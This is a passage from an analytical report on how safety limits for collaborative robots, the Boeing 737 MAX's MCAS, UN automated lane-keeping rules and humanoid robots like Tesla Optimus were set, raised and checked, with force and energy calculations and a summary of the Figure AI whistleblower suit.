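Two of the results are uncomfortable for anyone who thinks of cobots as inherently weak. The third robot was an ordinary industrial arm weighing about 255 kilograms, and in free impacts at up to 0.6 meters per second it stayed below 280 newtons even with no cover at all. Meanwhile the small Kuka, an arm sold as a cobot, exceeded 500 newtons against the fixed instrument even at low speeds once the researchers had switched off its torque monitoring and left the cover inactive. What separated the cobot from the industrial robot in a clamping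 accident was largely its ability to notice the accident. (The big arm was still much worse when it did clamp. Even with an active cover it passed 500 newtons at one test position at speeds above 0.3 meters per second.)

### Sixty impacts at 400 millimeters per second

Most installers set a cobot to stop at any touch, which is safe but slow. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026) tested a UR10e that stops only when the estimated force of a contact exceeds the limit. When the robot's cover detects a touch, the software identifies which part of the arm made contact and uses the formula to estimate the force from that part's speed and effective mass. In a mock packing task with hanging buckets of stones in the way, this cut the average time from 14.5 seconds to 8 seconds at 600 millimeters per second.

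The method is safe only if its estimates are at least as high as the real forces. To check this for clamping, the researchers drove the arm into a fixed instrument 60 times at 400 millimeters per second. The robot's safety controller kept interrupting the experiment, so they laid 3 centimeters of foam on the instrument, which lowered the readings by about 20 percent. The measured force averaged 98 newtons (standard deviation 44), or 117 newtons (standard deviation 53) after correction for the foam. The two versions of the estimate were 175 and 210 newtons. Because both were higher than the measurements and the 140-newton limit, the researchers call the method conservative and therefore safe by the ISO standard.

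The average is the wrong figure for that claim, because a limit of 140 newtons is less than half a standard deviation above the mean of 117. If the forces followed a bell curve, about a third of the impacts would have exceeded the limit. The robot also stopped in these tests because both estimates were over the limit. The measured forces therefore include the benefit of a stop that the formula ignores, and they don't show how hard the arm would press if it kept moving.

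Under the lenient reading, which allows up to 280 newtons in the first half second, nearly all 60 impacts would have passed. Ten years after ISO published the limits, whether a robot passes a test can still depend on which of two limits the tester applies. Rustler and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration of feasibility and say that a real installation would need more precise measurements wherever clamping could occur.

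### Payload and top speed by generation

While researchers debated differences of tenths of a meter per second in speed limits, manufacturers were selling faster robot arms. The figures below come from Universal Robots' data sheets and product pages.

| Generation | Arm | Reach (mm) | Payload (kg) | Tool speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | UR5 | 850 | 5 | about 1 (typical) |
| e-Series | UR5e | 850 | 5 | 4 (maximum) |
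| UR Series | UR20 (2022) | 1,750 | 20 | 5 (maximum) |
| UR Series | UR30 | 1,300 | 30 | 4 (maximum) |
| UR Series | UR15 (May 2025) | 1,300 | 15 | 5 (maximum) |
| UR Series | UR18 (October 2025) | 950 | 18 | 4 (maximum) |
| g-Series | UR18g-950 (2026) | 950 | 18 | 4 (maximum) |

The jump from 1 to 4 meters per second is partly an illusion. Universal Robots (2015) gives the UR5's tool speed as "ca. 1 m/s", and Universal Robots' *Technical details UR5* labels the figure "typical". The joints of the UR5 turn at up to 180 degrees per second, exactly as fast as those in Universal Robots' *UR5e Technical specification*. With the arm stretched out to 0.85 meters, the base joint alone would move the tool at

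π × 0.85 = 2.7 m/s

The old arm could therefore go much faster than 1 meter per second, and the company mainly changed the speed it published. The UR15, however, is a faster arm. Universal Robots' *UR15 Technical specification* (2025) lists maximum speeds of 240 degrees per second for the elbow and 300 for the wrists, and the company advertised pick-and-place cycle times up to 30 percent shorter than those of its other models.

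Payload growth is easier to establish. Universal Robots' first three arms could carry 3, 5 and 10 kilograms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Universal Robots Introduces Its Strongest Robotic Arm Yet*, and its UR Series now goes up to 30 kilograms. Some increases came without a new model. In 2021 the company launched an enhanced UR10e with 25 percent more payload, so an arm labeled UR10e may be rated for 10 or 12.5 kilograms. In 2025 it raised the UR5e's payload from 5 to 7.5 kilograms and renamed it the UR7e. A force test on the old arm would not cover use of the extra capacity.

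Universal Robots' latest generation is no faster so far. The 18-kilogram arm in its g-Series, announced in September 2026, has the same top speed as the previous year's UR18. Competitors are still raising speeds, though. ABB Robotics advertises 5.8 meters per second for a new cobot family with payloads of up to 30 kilograms.

None of these arms may touch a person at its top speed. The g-Series arm that carries 15 kilograms at up to 5 meters per second weighs 40.7 kilograms, so by the 2016 rule its effective mass with a full load is about 35 kilograms. The contact formula then limits it to 1.33 meters per second toward a free hand and 0.17 toward a trapped one. The loaded arm has roughly 440 joules of kinetic energy at top speed and about half a joule at 0.17 meters per second.

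The two speeds differ because of the robot's settings. Svarny and colleagues list two of the UR10e's four safety presets. The stricter of the two caps the tool at 0.75 meters per second, 120 newtons and 200 watts. The other, the most permissive of the four, allows 5 meters per second, 250 newtons and 1,000 watts. In 2013 Universal Robots was still advertising the UR5 as tested for collaborative operation under the 2006 standard, which set a cap of 80 watts or 150 newtons. The UR10e can thus be set to use more than twelve times the power that standard allowed. In this report's terms, the speed limit on a modern cobot is an enforced ceiling, and anyone with the password can raise it.

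### Keeping people out of reach

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot arm use its full speed around people, provided it always stops before they reach it. The simplest version is a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when someone crosses it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes more flexible systems that measure a person's position continuously, so the robot can start again when the person has moved far enough away.

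The distance required is the sum of everything that can close the gap before the arm stands still:

*S* = *v*_H(*T*_R + *T*_S) + *v*_R*T*_R + *B* + *Z*

Here *v*_H is the person's walking speed and *v*_R is the robot's speed. *T*_R is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, *T*_S is the time the robot needs to stop, and *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking. *Z* is a margin for errors in measuring position and for the person's arm or hand, which the sensor might miss.

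The two UR10e presets also limit stopping, to 0.3 seconds and 0.3 meters in the stricter one and to 1 second and 2 meters in the most permissive. Suppose that the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, that the margin is 0.1 meters, and that people approach at 1.6 meters per second, the value Thumm and colleagues take from the safety standards. If the arm uses everything the preset allows, the distances are

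strict: 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1 m

permissive: 1.6 × 1.1 + 5 × 0.1 + 2 + 0.1 = 4.4 m

A fast arm therefore needs a lot of empty floor, and most of the 4.4 meters comes from braking. Installers can shrink the distance by slowing the arm gradually as someone approaches. They can also combine the two methods, running the arm at full speed while people are far away and at contact-safe speed when they are close.

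Thumm and colleagues go further and check every movement in advance. In each control cycle, their software plans the next small step and a braking maneuver to follow it. It then calculates everywhere the robot and each part of the person's body could be before the arm stops. The robot takes the step if these regions don't overlap, or if the arm would be slow enough at contact to stay below the pain and injury thresholds. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking maneuver that passed these checks. Methods like this let an arm keep working with a person about 20 centimeters away.

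### From a weak arm to a reliable sensor

Speed and separation monitoring protects people without relying on the robot being weak. It can justify a higher limit if there is evidence that the sensor, the software behind it and the brakes work.

Part of that evidence is well developed. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the 2025 standard accepts a safety function for ordinary industrial robots if its probability of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Universal Robots gave the UR5 a design life of 35,000 hours. Over that time, a function that barely met this limit would have about a 1.6 percent chance of failing dangerously. Most such failures would hurt nobody, because someone would also have to be in the robot's way at the time.

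That figure covers equipment failure, but not equipment that works as designed in a situation the designer didn't foresee. This is where a sensor differs most from a motor too weak to injure anyone, whose safety doesn't depend on detecting people or reacting in time. Thumm's guarantee holds only if the error and delay in measuring a person's position stay within known bounds, which the team achieved with a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. On a factory floor, someone may run, or crouch behind a pallet. In the 1.1 seconds before the arm stops, a person moving at 3 meters per second covers 1.5 meters more than the permissive example allows for. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the required distance grows by 1.3 meters.

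Cobots that work by power and force limiting already relied on sensing for clamping before arms became fast. The small Kuka in Svarny's tests needed its torque monitoring to stay under 500 newtons even at very low speed. Thumm and colleagues note that stopping after contact is too slow to reduce the first force peak much, and that only low speed or padding helps there. For most cobots on sale, the safety argument has always combined a fairly light arm, a speed setting and a collision detector, but the arm itself contributes less as top speeds rise.

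Buyers may not have noticed this. Flinders University's *Collaborative robot implementation guide* describes the UR10e as "speed and force limited" and says it needs no cage. That description is fair when the arm runs in its stricter presets, but dangerous when it moves at 5 meters per second with no scanner. The guide makes the safety claim about the product, although the evidence for it applies to a particular installation.

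### ISO 10218:2025 and the return of the weak robot

The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218 tries to correct this by changing its vocabulary. According to Ferraro and colleagues, it replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", meaning a task that a person and a robot carry out in the same safeguarded space. In principle, any industrial robot could be part of one. The standard also no longer counts the monitored stop, one of the 2016 specification's four ways to share a workspace, as a collaborative capability. Its second part adopts the 2016 specification's contact limits, and Rustler and colleagues still use 140 and 280 newtons for the hand. The limits for the hand have therefore stayed the same for a decade while advertised speeds and payloads increased.

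The new edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has to meet three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms;
- its tool can't move faster than 250 millimeters per second;
- it can't push with more than 50 newtons.

The Class I limits apply to the arm's maximum capability without help from any safety function, so a strong robot with a software limit of 50 newtons doesn't qualify. The standard therefore sets an inherent ceiling for Class I and requires a force test to verify it. Every other robot is Class II, whether it's a cobot or a 255-kilogram industrial arm. No arm in the table above comes close to qualifying for Class I, since even the original UR5 typically moved at four times the permitted speed.

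In return, the safety functions of Class I robots need only reach performance level b, whereas Class II requires level d. The scale runs from a to e, with e the least likely to fail dangerously. A designer can reach level b with a single circuit that doesn't monitor itself. This is sensible up to a point, because less depends on the electronics if the arm is too weak to hurt anyone.

Nine in ten of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at the chewing muscle by 26 newtons, although Ferraro and colleagues write that the 50-newton threshold lies below the onset of pain everywhere on the body that the Mainz researchers tested. The standard is also inconsistent about the minimum contact area, which it assumes is half a square centimeter in one place and a full square centimeter in another. On the smaller area, 50 newtons produces ten times the pressure that the designers of the Delft arm allowed with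 the same force. Class I probably does rule out serious injury from a blunt arm, but it would be too strong to call it painless.

The class also excludes whatever the customer attaches, because the first part of the standard covers the robot without its tool. A Class I arm holding a welding torch is a high-risk machine, but the arm's own protective stop may only be at level b. If the installer connects that stop in series with a better one for the torch, the combination still only reaches level b. The installer has to add an independent safety function or choose an arm with better electronics, which may well mean a stronger robot.

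### Injuries

All of this evidence concerns forces on springs. Kirschner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field lacks the verified injury data needed to estimate how badly a robot might hurt someone. Thumm and colleagues report that pain studies with blunt objects broadly support the ISO limits, although the results vary a lot. But for sharp or edged objects pressed against a trapped body part, they cite experiments on tissue in which the limits were too high to prevent skin damage.

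Accident records could in principle settle whether cobots are safe in use, but they would have to include how often people were within reach, how fast the arm was moving, which safety settings were active and what the arm was holding. Without those details, a low accident count could mean that the force limits work, that the scanners work, or that workers keep their distance from a machine that moves at 5 meters per second. Universal Robots alone has delivered more than 100,000 arms, and a fleet of that size would log 3 million hours after 30 hours of operation each. If no serious injury occurred in that time, the injury rate would be below one per million operating hours with 95 percent confidence. But that rate would not measure the risk to people near the arm if it spent most of those hours with nobody nearby.

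## 2011 to 2023: limits raised in aircraft and cars

Boeing quadrupled the authority of an automatic function on its 737 MAX airliner a year before regulators approved the aircraft. The United Nations more than doubled the speed limit for automated lane keeping in cars two years after first setting it. Both original limits were low enough that a person could probably cope if the system failed, and there were sensible reasons to raise them. The cases differ in whether anyone checked that the old safety argument still held.

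### A small push on the tail

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large to fit under the old wings, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In a tight turn at high speed, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled on it, but US rules require the force to change smoothly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then settled on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

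MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. They tilt the stabilizer only to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pulling on the column. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevators can't counter it.

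In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees out of 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency. It could act only above a certain angle of attack and a certain G-force, which rarely occur together on airline flights. Boeing reasoned that if MCAS misfired, a pilot could hold the nose up with the column alone and then trim away the force. Boeing rated such a fault "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic".

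Only software enforced this ceiling, stopping the stabilizer at 0.6 degrees when the motor could drive it much farther. The limit was a good one because it made the pilot's reaction time almost irrelevant. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. At that rate, it would reach the limit in 2.2 seconds. Designers assumed that a pilot needs about 4 seconds to notice a fault and respond, by which time the stabilizer would have stopped.

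### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly when it came close to stalling at low speed. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so MCAS had to tilt the stabilizer farther to have the same effect. On March 30, 2016, the leaders of the MAX program approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about 60 percent of its nose-down travel.

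The new version of MCAS had to work at 1g, the ordinary force of level flight, so a high G-force could no longer be a condition for activation. MCAS now needed only a high angle of attack, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, according to the Indonesian conclusions that AirInsight reproduces. Having the flaps up and the autopilot off is normal soon after takeoff. The G-force condition had kept a false angle-of-attack reading from triggering MCAS in level flight. Without that condition, one faulty sensor could trigger it, because MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

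The "major" rating made a single sensor acceptable. A major fault may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a fault at the next level, "hazardous", may occur no more than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that a sensor failed about once in a million hours, which is within the limit for a major fault but ten times too often for a hazardous one. That estimate rests on a single failure in the young MAX fleet. Boeing's longer record for the 737 shows 25 stall warnings in 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by faulty sensors, which suggests a rate close to one in 10 million. But even a very reliable sensor will sometimes fail, and MCAS had no second reading to compare it with.

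### Why 2.5 degrees was not the real limit

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation. When a pilot used the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset, and five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it could move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees. MCAS also moved the stabilizer faster than the switch did. With the flaps up, the switch moved it at 0.2 degrees per second, so the pilot needed 12.5 seconds to undo the 2.5 degrees that MCAS applied in 9.3 seconds.

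Suppose a pilot trims back 1 degree after each activation:

1. The first activation moves the stabilizer to 2.5 degrees, and the pilot brings it back to 1.5.
2. The second moves it to 4.0 degrees, and the pilot brings it back to 3.0.
3. The third drives it to the end of its travel at 4.2 degrees.

This takes about 43 seconds. The effective capability of MCAS was therefore the full 4.2 degrees, seven times the original limit.

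Boeing had also disabled a protection that would have stopped this. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dive, interrupts any electric nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing turned that interruption off whenever MCAS was active.

Boeing already had a weaker version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, had limited power, and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel", partly because the tanker already used it. But the safety of the tanker's version depended on restrictions that the MAX version lacked.

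### The safety assessment that stopped at Revision C

Revision C of Boeing's requirements for the MCAS software covered only high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. A review panel found that Boeing had not updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any later version.

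Boeing reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so adding low speeds required no new assessment. This is plausible for a single activation, because the tail is more powerful at high speed, but it doesn't cover repeated activations. Boeing judged those no worse than a single one because it assumed pilots would fully restore the trim each time. AirlineRatings, citing the Indonesian findings, reported that because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator.

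Some Boeing engineers asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS worked against his attempts to trim. A colleague replied that this wasn't a safety issue, except that the stabilizer could gradually end up far out of position if a pilot kept struggling against MCAS. Participants in a meeting two days later concluded that no redesign or further flight testing was necessary.

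In a 2012 Boeing simulator test, one pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer during a turn and called the outcome "catastrophic". The stabilizer in the test apparently kept moving until the pilot cut it off, so the result doesn't show that the 0.6-degree version of MCAS was dangerous. But at MCAS's rate, 10 seconds of movement is 2.7 degrees, which is well above the old limit and just above the new one. Boeing cited the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

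Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew about the redesign. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the agency of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had observed the new version on test flights. The review panel found that the certification plans did not describe the wider range, and that the FAA had delegated approval of MCAS safety documents to Boeing staff. About three hours after the program's leaders approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

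### Two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than 2 seconds, but the stabilizer still moved for a total of 10 seconds. He controlled the aircraft for several minutes by trimming against each activation. He then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to offset the activations. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds (about 460 newtons), above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a brief two-handed pull. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

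The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening, and then switched off the electric trim. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

Boeing was right that pilots would pull on the column quickly, but wrong to assume that they would also restore the trim each time or recognize the fault as a runaway stabilizer. KNKT points out that an ordinary runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped and started, and that false speed and altitude warnings were also distracting the crew.

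### The repair

The FAA's August 2020 preliminary summary of its MAX review lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors and to disable MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that a pilot couldn't control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

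The last change restores the original safety argument and improves it. The old limit of 0.6 degrees was a proxy for what a pilot could overcome, and nobody rechecked that connection when the number changed. The new limit is defined by what the pilot can overcome, so engineers have to work that out again when they extend MCAS to new flight conditions. This limit also relies on pilots pulling back, which the captains on both Lion Air flights did within about 3 seconds.

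### A 60 km/h limit for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions under which a car may steer, brake and accelerate in its lane without the driver watching the road. It dates from June 2020 and came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h and did not allow lane changes. It applied only to roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and a ban on pedestrians and cyclists. In practice, these limits restricted use to traffic jams on motorways.

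At that speed, a car that can't handle a situation can simply stop in its lane. It first signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop. The table shows how much harder stopping becomes at 130 km/h, assuming the car brakes at 5 meters per second squared.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 28 m | 130 m |
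| Braking time | 3.3 s | 7.2 s |

The braking distance is almost five times as long because it rises with the square of the speed, and the car's sensors have to detect obstacles at least that far ahead. Stopping in the lane is also reasonable only in slow traffic, where other drivers expect the car in front to stop. On a fast-moving motorway, a stationary car is a serious hazard.

### What came with 130 km/h

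Germany proposed the higher limit in September 2020, four months before the original regulation came into force, so the 60 km/h cap was close to a first step. Eleven delegations, including those of China, France and the UK, broadly supported the proposal and offered technical comments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the negotiations.

Agreement still took 21 months. In May 2022, a special group co-chaired by the UK was still discussing when cars traveling above 60 km/h should be able to change lanes and when a car could cross a lane marking to avoid a collision (GlobalAutoRegs). The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the amendment in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023.

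The amendment added provisions for changing lanes, for bringing the car to a safe stop when the driver doesn't respond, and for reacting to emergency vehicles. The lane-change and safe-stop provisions address the weakness of the old argument at high speed, since a car that can change lanes may not have to stop in the path of fast traffic. Cars must also record when the system is active and when it starts a lane change, according to Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*. These recordings help investigators find out what the system was doing before a crash.

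This is close to a justified increase, because before anyone could use the higher limit, the negotiators replaced part of the protection that low speed had provided. Each carmaker still has to show that its own system can change lanes safely at the speed it wants to offer, since a rule requiring safe lane changes is not evidence that any particular car can make them.

### What Mercedes-Benz did with the higher limit

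Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a system approved under the regulation, in Germany in 2022 with a top speed of 60 km/h. It raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025, still well below what the amendment permits. The company has since paused work on such systems because they proved too limited in real conditions, and it doesn't expect fully autonomous cars before 2030, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (November 2026).

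Mercedes-Benz is turning instead to systems that drivers have to supervise. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a motorway assistant, due in Germany at the end of 2026, that steers at up to 130 km/h while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It can also start lane changes by itself, but the driver must always be ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz plans to offer it in the US in 2027 at up to 85 miles per hour (137 km/h), according to *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia).

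Regulation 157 doesn't cover this assistant, because the driver remains responsible. Mercedes-Benz can therefore offer 130 km/h without showing that the car could handle a failure on its own for 10 seconds. The safety argument depends on the driver's attention, much as Boeing's came to depend on the pilot's. At 130 km/h, a driver who takes 4 seconds to notice a problem and react travels 144 meters in that time. Boeing's figure of 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots who know that a fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. The assistant may still be safe, depending on how well it keeps drivers watching the road.

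### The two increases compared

| | MCAS | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 0.6 degrees per activation | 60 km/h |
| New limit | 2.5 degrees per activation | 130 km/h |
| Who asked for it | Boeing's engineers, after test flights | Germany |
| Who reviewed it | Boeing's program leaders; the FAA saw only parts | National experts and the UN's vehicle forum |
| Was the safety analysis redone? | No documented analysis after Revision C | Negotiators revised the requirements; carmakers must analyze each system |
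| Protections | G-force condition removed; trim interruption disabled | Lane-change, safe-stop and recording rules added |
| What followed | Two crashes, 346 deaths and a redesign | Drive Pilot reached 95 km/h, then Mercedes-Benz paused it |

The outcomes are weaker evidence than they might appear in the table. Drive Pilot never used the full 130 km/h, so its history isn't evidence that the amendment made that speed safe. Boeing's process can be criticized without hindsight, because its own engineers had raised both the single sensor and the repeated activations before the aircraft carried passengers. The review panel believed greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

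Both cases involved commercial interests. Germany is home to several large carmakers, and Boeing wanted to avoid expensive pilot training. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The limit of 0.6 degrees was in an engineering document that Boeing could revise by itself. Germany had no comparable way to play down its change, because the limit of 60 km/h was in a published regulation and other governments had to agree to raise it.

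## 2021 to 2026: humanoid robots people were meant to overpower

Boeing first argued that MCAS was safe because a pilot could overpower it. Elon Musk made the same kind of argument in August 2021, when he announced a humanoid robot called the Tesla Bot, later Optimus, and said "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it." He said Tesla was building this limit into the robot's mechanics, which would make it an inherent ceiling.

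Tesla planned a robot that would stand 1.73 meters tall, weigh 57 kilograms and move at up to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work*). It would carry 45 pounds (20 kilograms) and lift 150 pounds (68 kilograms) (Morris, 2021, *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*). Nobody could check these figures because Tesla had no robot to show, and an actor in a bodysuit danced on stage instead.

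### Slow enough to outrun

Five miles per hour is 2.24 meters per second, or a mile in 12 minutes. Most healthy adults can run faster than that, at least for a while. Toddlers and people with walking frames can't, and running doesn't help anyone who is cornered or already within reach of the robot's arms.

The claim about strength is harder to support. A robot that can lift more than its own weight is not obviously weaker than an ordinary adult, and it is much stronger than a child. Lifting 68 kilograms takes 667 newtons and holding 20 kilograms takes 200, while ISO's limit for clamping a hand is 140 newtons. These figures don't show how hard the robot could squeeze, because a lift uses the whole body.

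Neither part of Musk's claim covers an accidental collision. Suppose the robot jogs into a standing adult at full speed, and treat it as a solid block of 57 kilograms. ISO's values for the chest are an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter, so the contact formula gives

*μ* = (57 × 40) / (57 + 40) = 23.5 kg

*F* = 2.24 × √(23.5 × 25,000) ≈ 1,700 N

The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons. A real robot's joints give way, so the true force would probably be lower, but to comply it would have to be no more than a sixth of the calculated force. By the formula, the robot could touch someone's chest at no more than 0.37 meters per second, about a quarter of walking pace. Most people could outrun the planned Tesla Bot, but its top speed was far above this limit for contact.

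### Optimus after the announcement

The prototype that Tesla showed in September 2022 weighed 73 kilograms, 16 more than planned. Tesla also showed one of the robot's actuators lifting a half-ton grand piano. Much less force would reach the hand, because an actuator inside a limb pulls close to the joint. But if this one pulled 4 centimeters from the joint, a hand 80 centimeters away could still push with about 245 newtons. With actuators this strong, any guarantee that people can overpower the robot probably has to come from software, which would make the limit an enforced ceiling.

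In a TED interview in April 2022, Musk had already proposed another safeguard: a chip that nobody could update remotely and that would stop the robot whenever anyone told it to. This is sensible, since a limit is harder to erode if nobody can change it over the internet. But it works only if the robot hears and recognizes the command, and stopping a walking robot is less simple than stopping a robot arm on a bench.

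Most of the news about Optimus in 2026 concerned production. Musk had predicted about 10,000 robots for 2025, then admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down '4D chess' theory on Tesla Optimus production*. By September, Tesla was building several hundred a week, but their hands kept breaking, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Musk was aiming for customer deliveries in late 2027.

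Leaked images of Tesla's third-generation humanoid robot show flexible covers where the legs meet the body, which could keep fingers out of the joints, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉第三代人形机器人长啥样？* (2026). The images don't confirm the final design. Such covers would help however strong the motors are, but they would protect people only from that one hazard.

In early December 2026, Tesla invited visitors at Battersea Power Station in London to take selfies with an Optimus, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026). Anyone posing for a selfie is within arm's reach of the robot, where being able to outrun it is of little use.

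Other makers have far exceeded Musk's limits. At Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2026, the winner, built by the phone company Honor, finished in about 50 minutes. It averaged 7 meters per second, three times the Tesla Bot's planned top speed and faster than any human has run the distance. A racing robot is not a household product, but people can no longer assume they could outrun a humanoid.

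Strength has become a selling point too. The Chinese company Unitree released a promotional video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped person, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news. Unitree had published no specifications for the H2-X, and the video does not make clear whether a person was steering it. But a company that advertises a robot lifting a car would struggle to argue later that its customers could overpower it.

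### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

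The central allegation concerns impact tests on Figure 02, a model that had worked on a BMW assembly line. In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports Gruendel's claim that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force that causes pain. Gruendel estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

"Twenty times" is hard to convert to newtons without knowing which pain threshold he used. Twenty times ISO's limit would be 1,300 newtons for clamping the face and 5,600 newtons for a brief blow to the hand. A court or an outside engineer would also need to know what the robot hit and whether the target could recoil.

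Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimeters) deep in the steel door. Another allegedly came within two feet (60 centimeters) of kicking someone in the head, according to *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post about the complaint.

His allegations about other protections matter more for the safety argument. A robot as strong as he describes could still be safe if it reliably detected people and stopped in time. But Gruendel claims that Figure's robots lacked reliable sensing of people, that the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and that its chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked how it looked. He also says that Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan and cut it back after they invested. If all this is true, Figure's robots were already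 too strong for weakness to keep people safe, and the company gave up protections that could have replaced it.

A verdict in Gruendel's case might not settle how hard the robot hits, because he could win even if his force estimate were too high, or lose even if it were right. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that one of the California laws he relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation. Another presumes retaliation if the employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint, unless the employer can rebut that.

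Figure has since moved on to Figure 03, which has softer coverings. In September 2026 the company melted down most of its Figure 02 robots to protect the hardware design. The old impact tests would be of little use in assessing a robot with a different surface anyway. Figure plans to lease robots to households for about $600 a month, so it needs measurements of the model it will deliver.

### Switching off the power makes it fall

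When something goes wrong with a robot arm, the controller can cut the power and let the brakes hold the arm still. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

The energy of the fall is easy to estimate. Treat the Tesla Bot as a uniform rod of mass *m* and height *L* that tips over around its feet. Its center of mass starts at half its height and ends at the floor, which releases

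*E* = *mgL*/2 = 57 × 9.81 × 1.73 / 2 = 484 J

The fall's energy is more than three times the 142 joules the robot has when jogging at full speed, and slightly more than the energy of the fully loaded 15-kilogram-payload cobot at its top speed of 5 meters per second. A chest reaches ISO's limit for a brief blow after absorbing about 1.6 joules, so even a small part of the fall's energy would exceed that limit.

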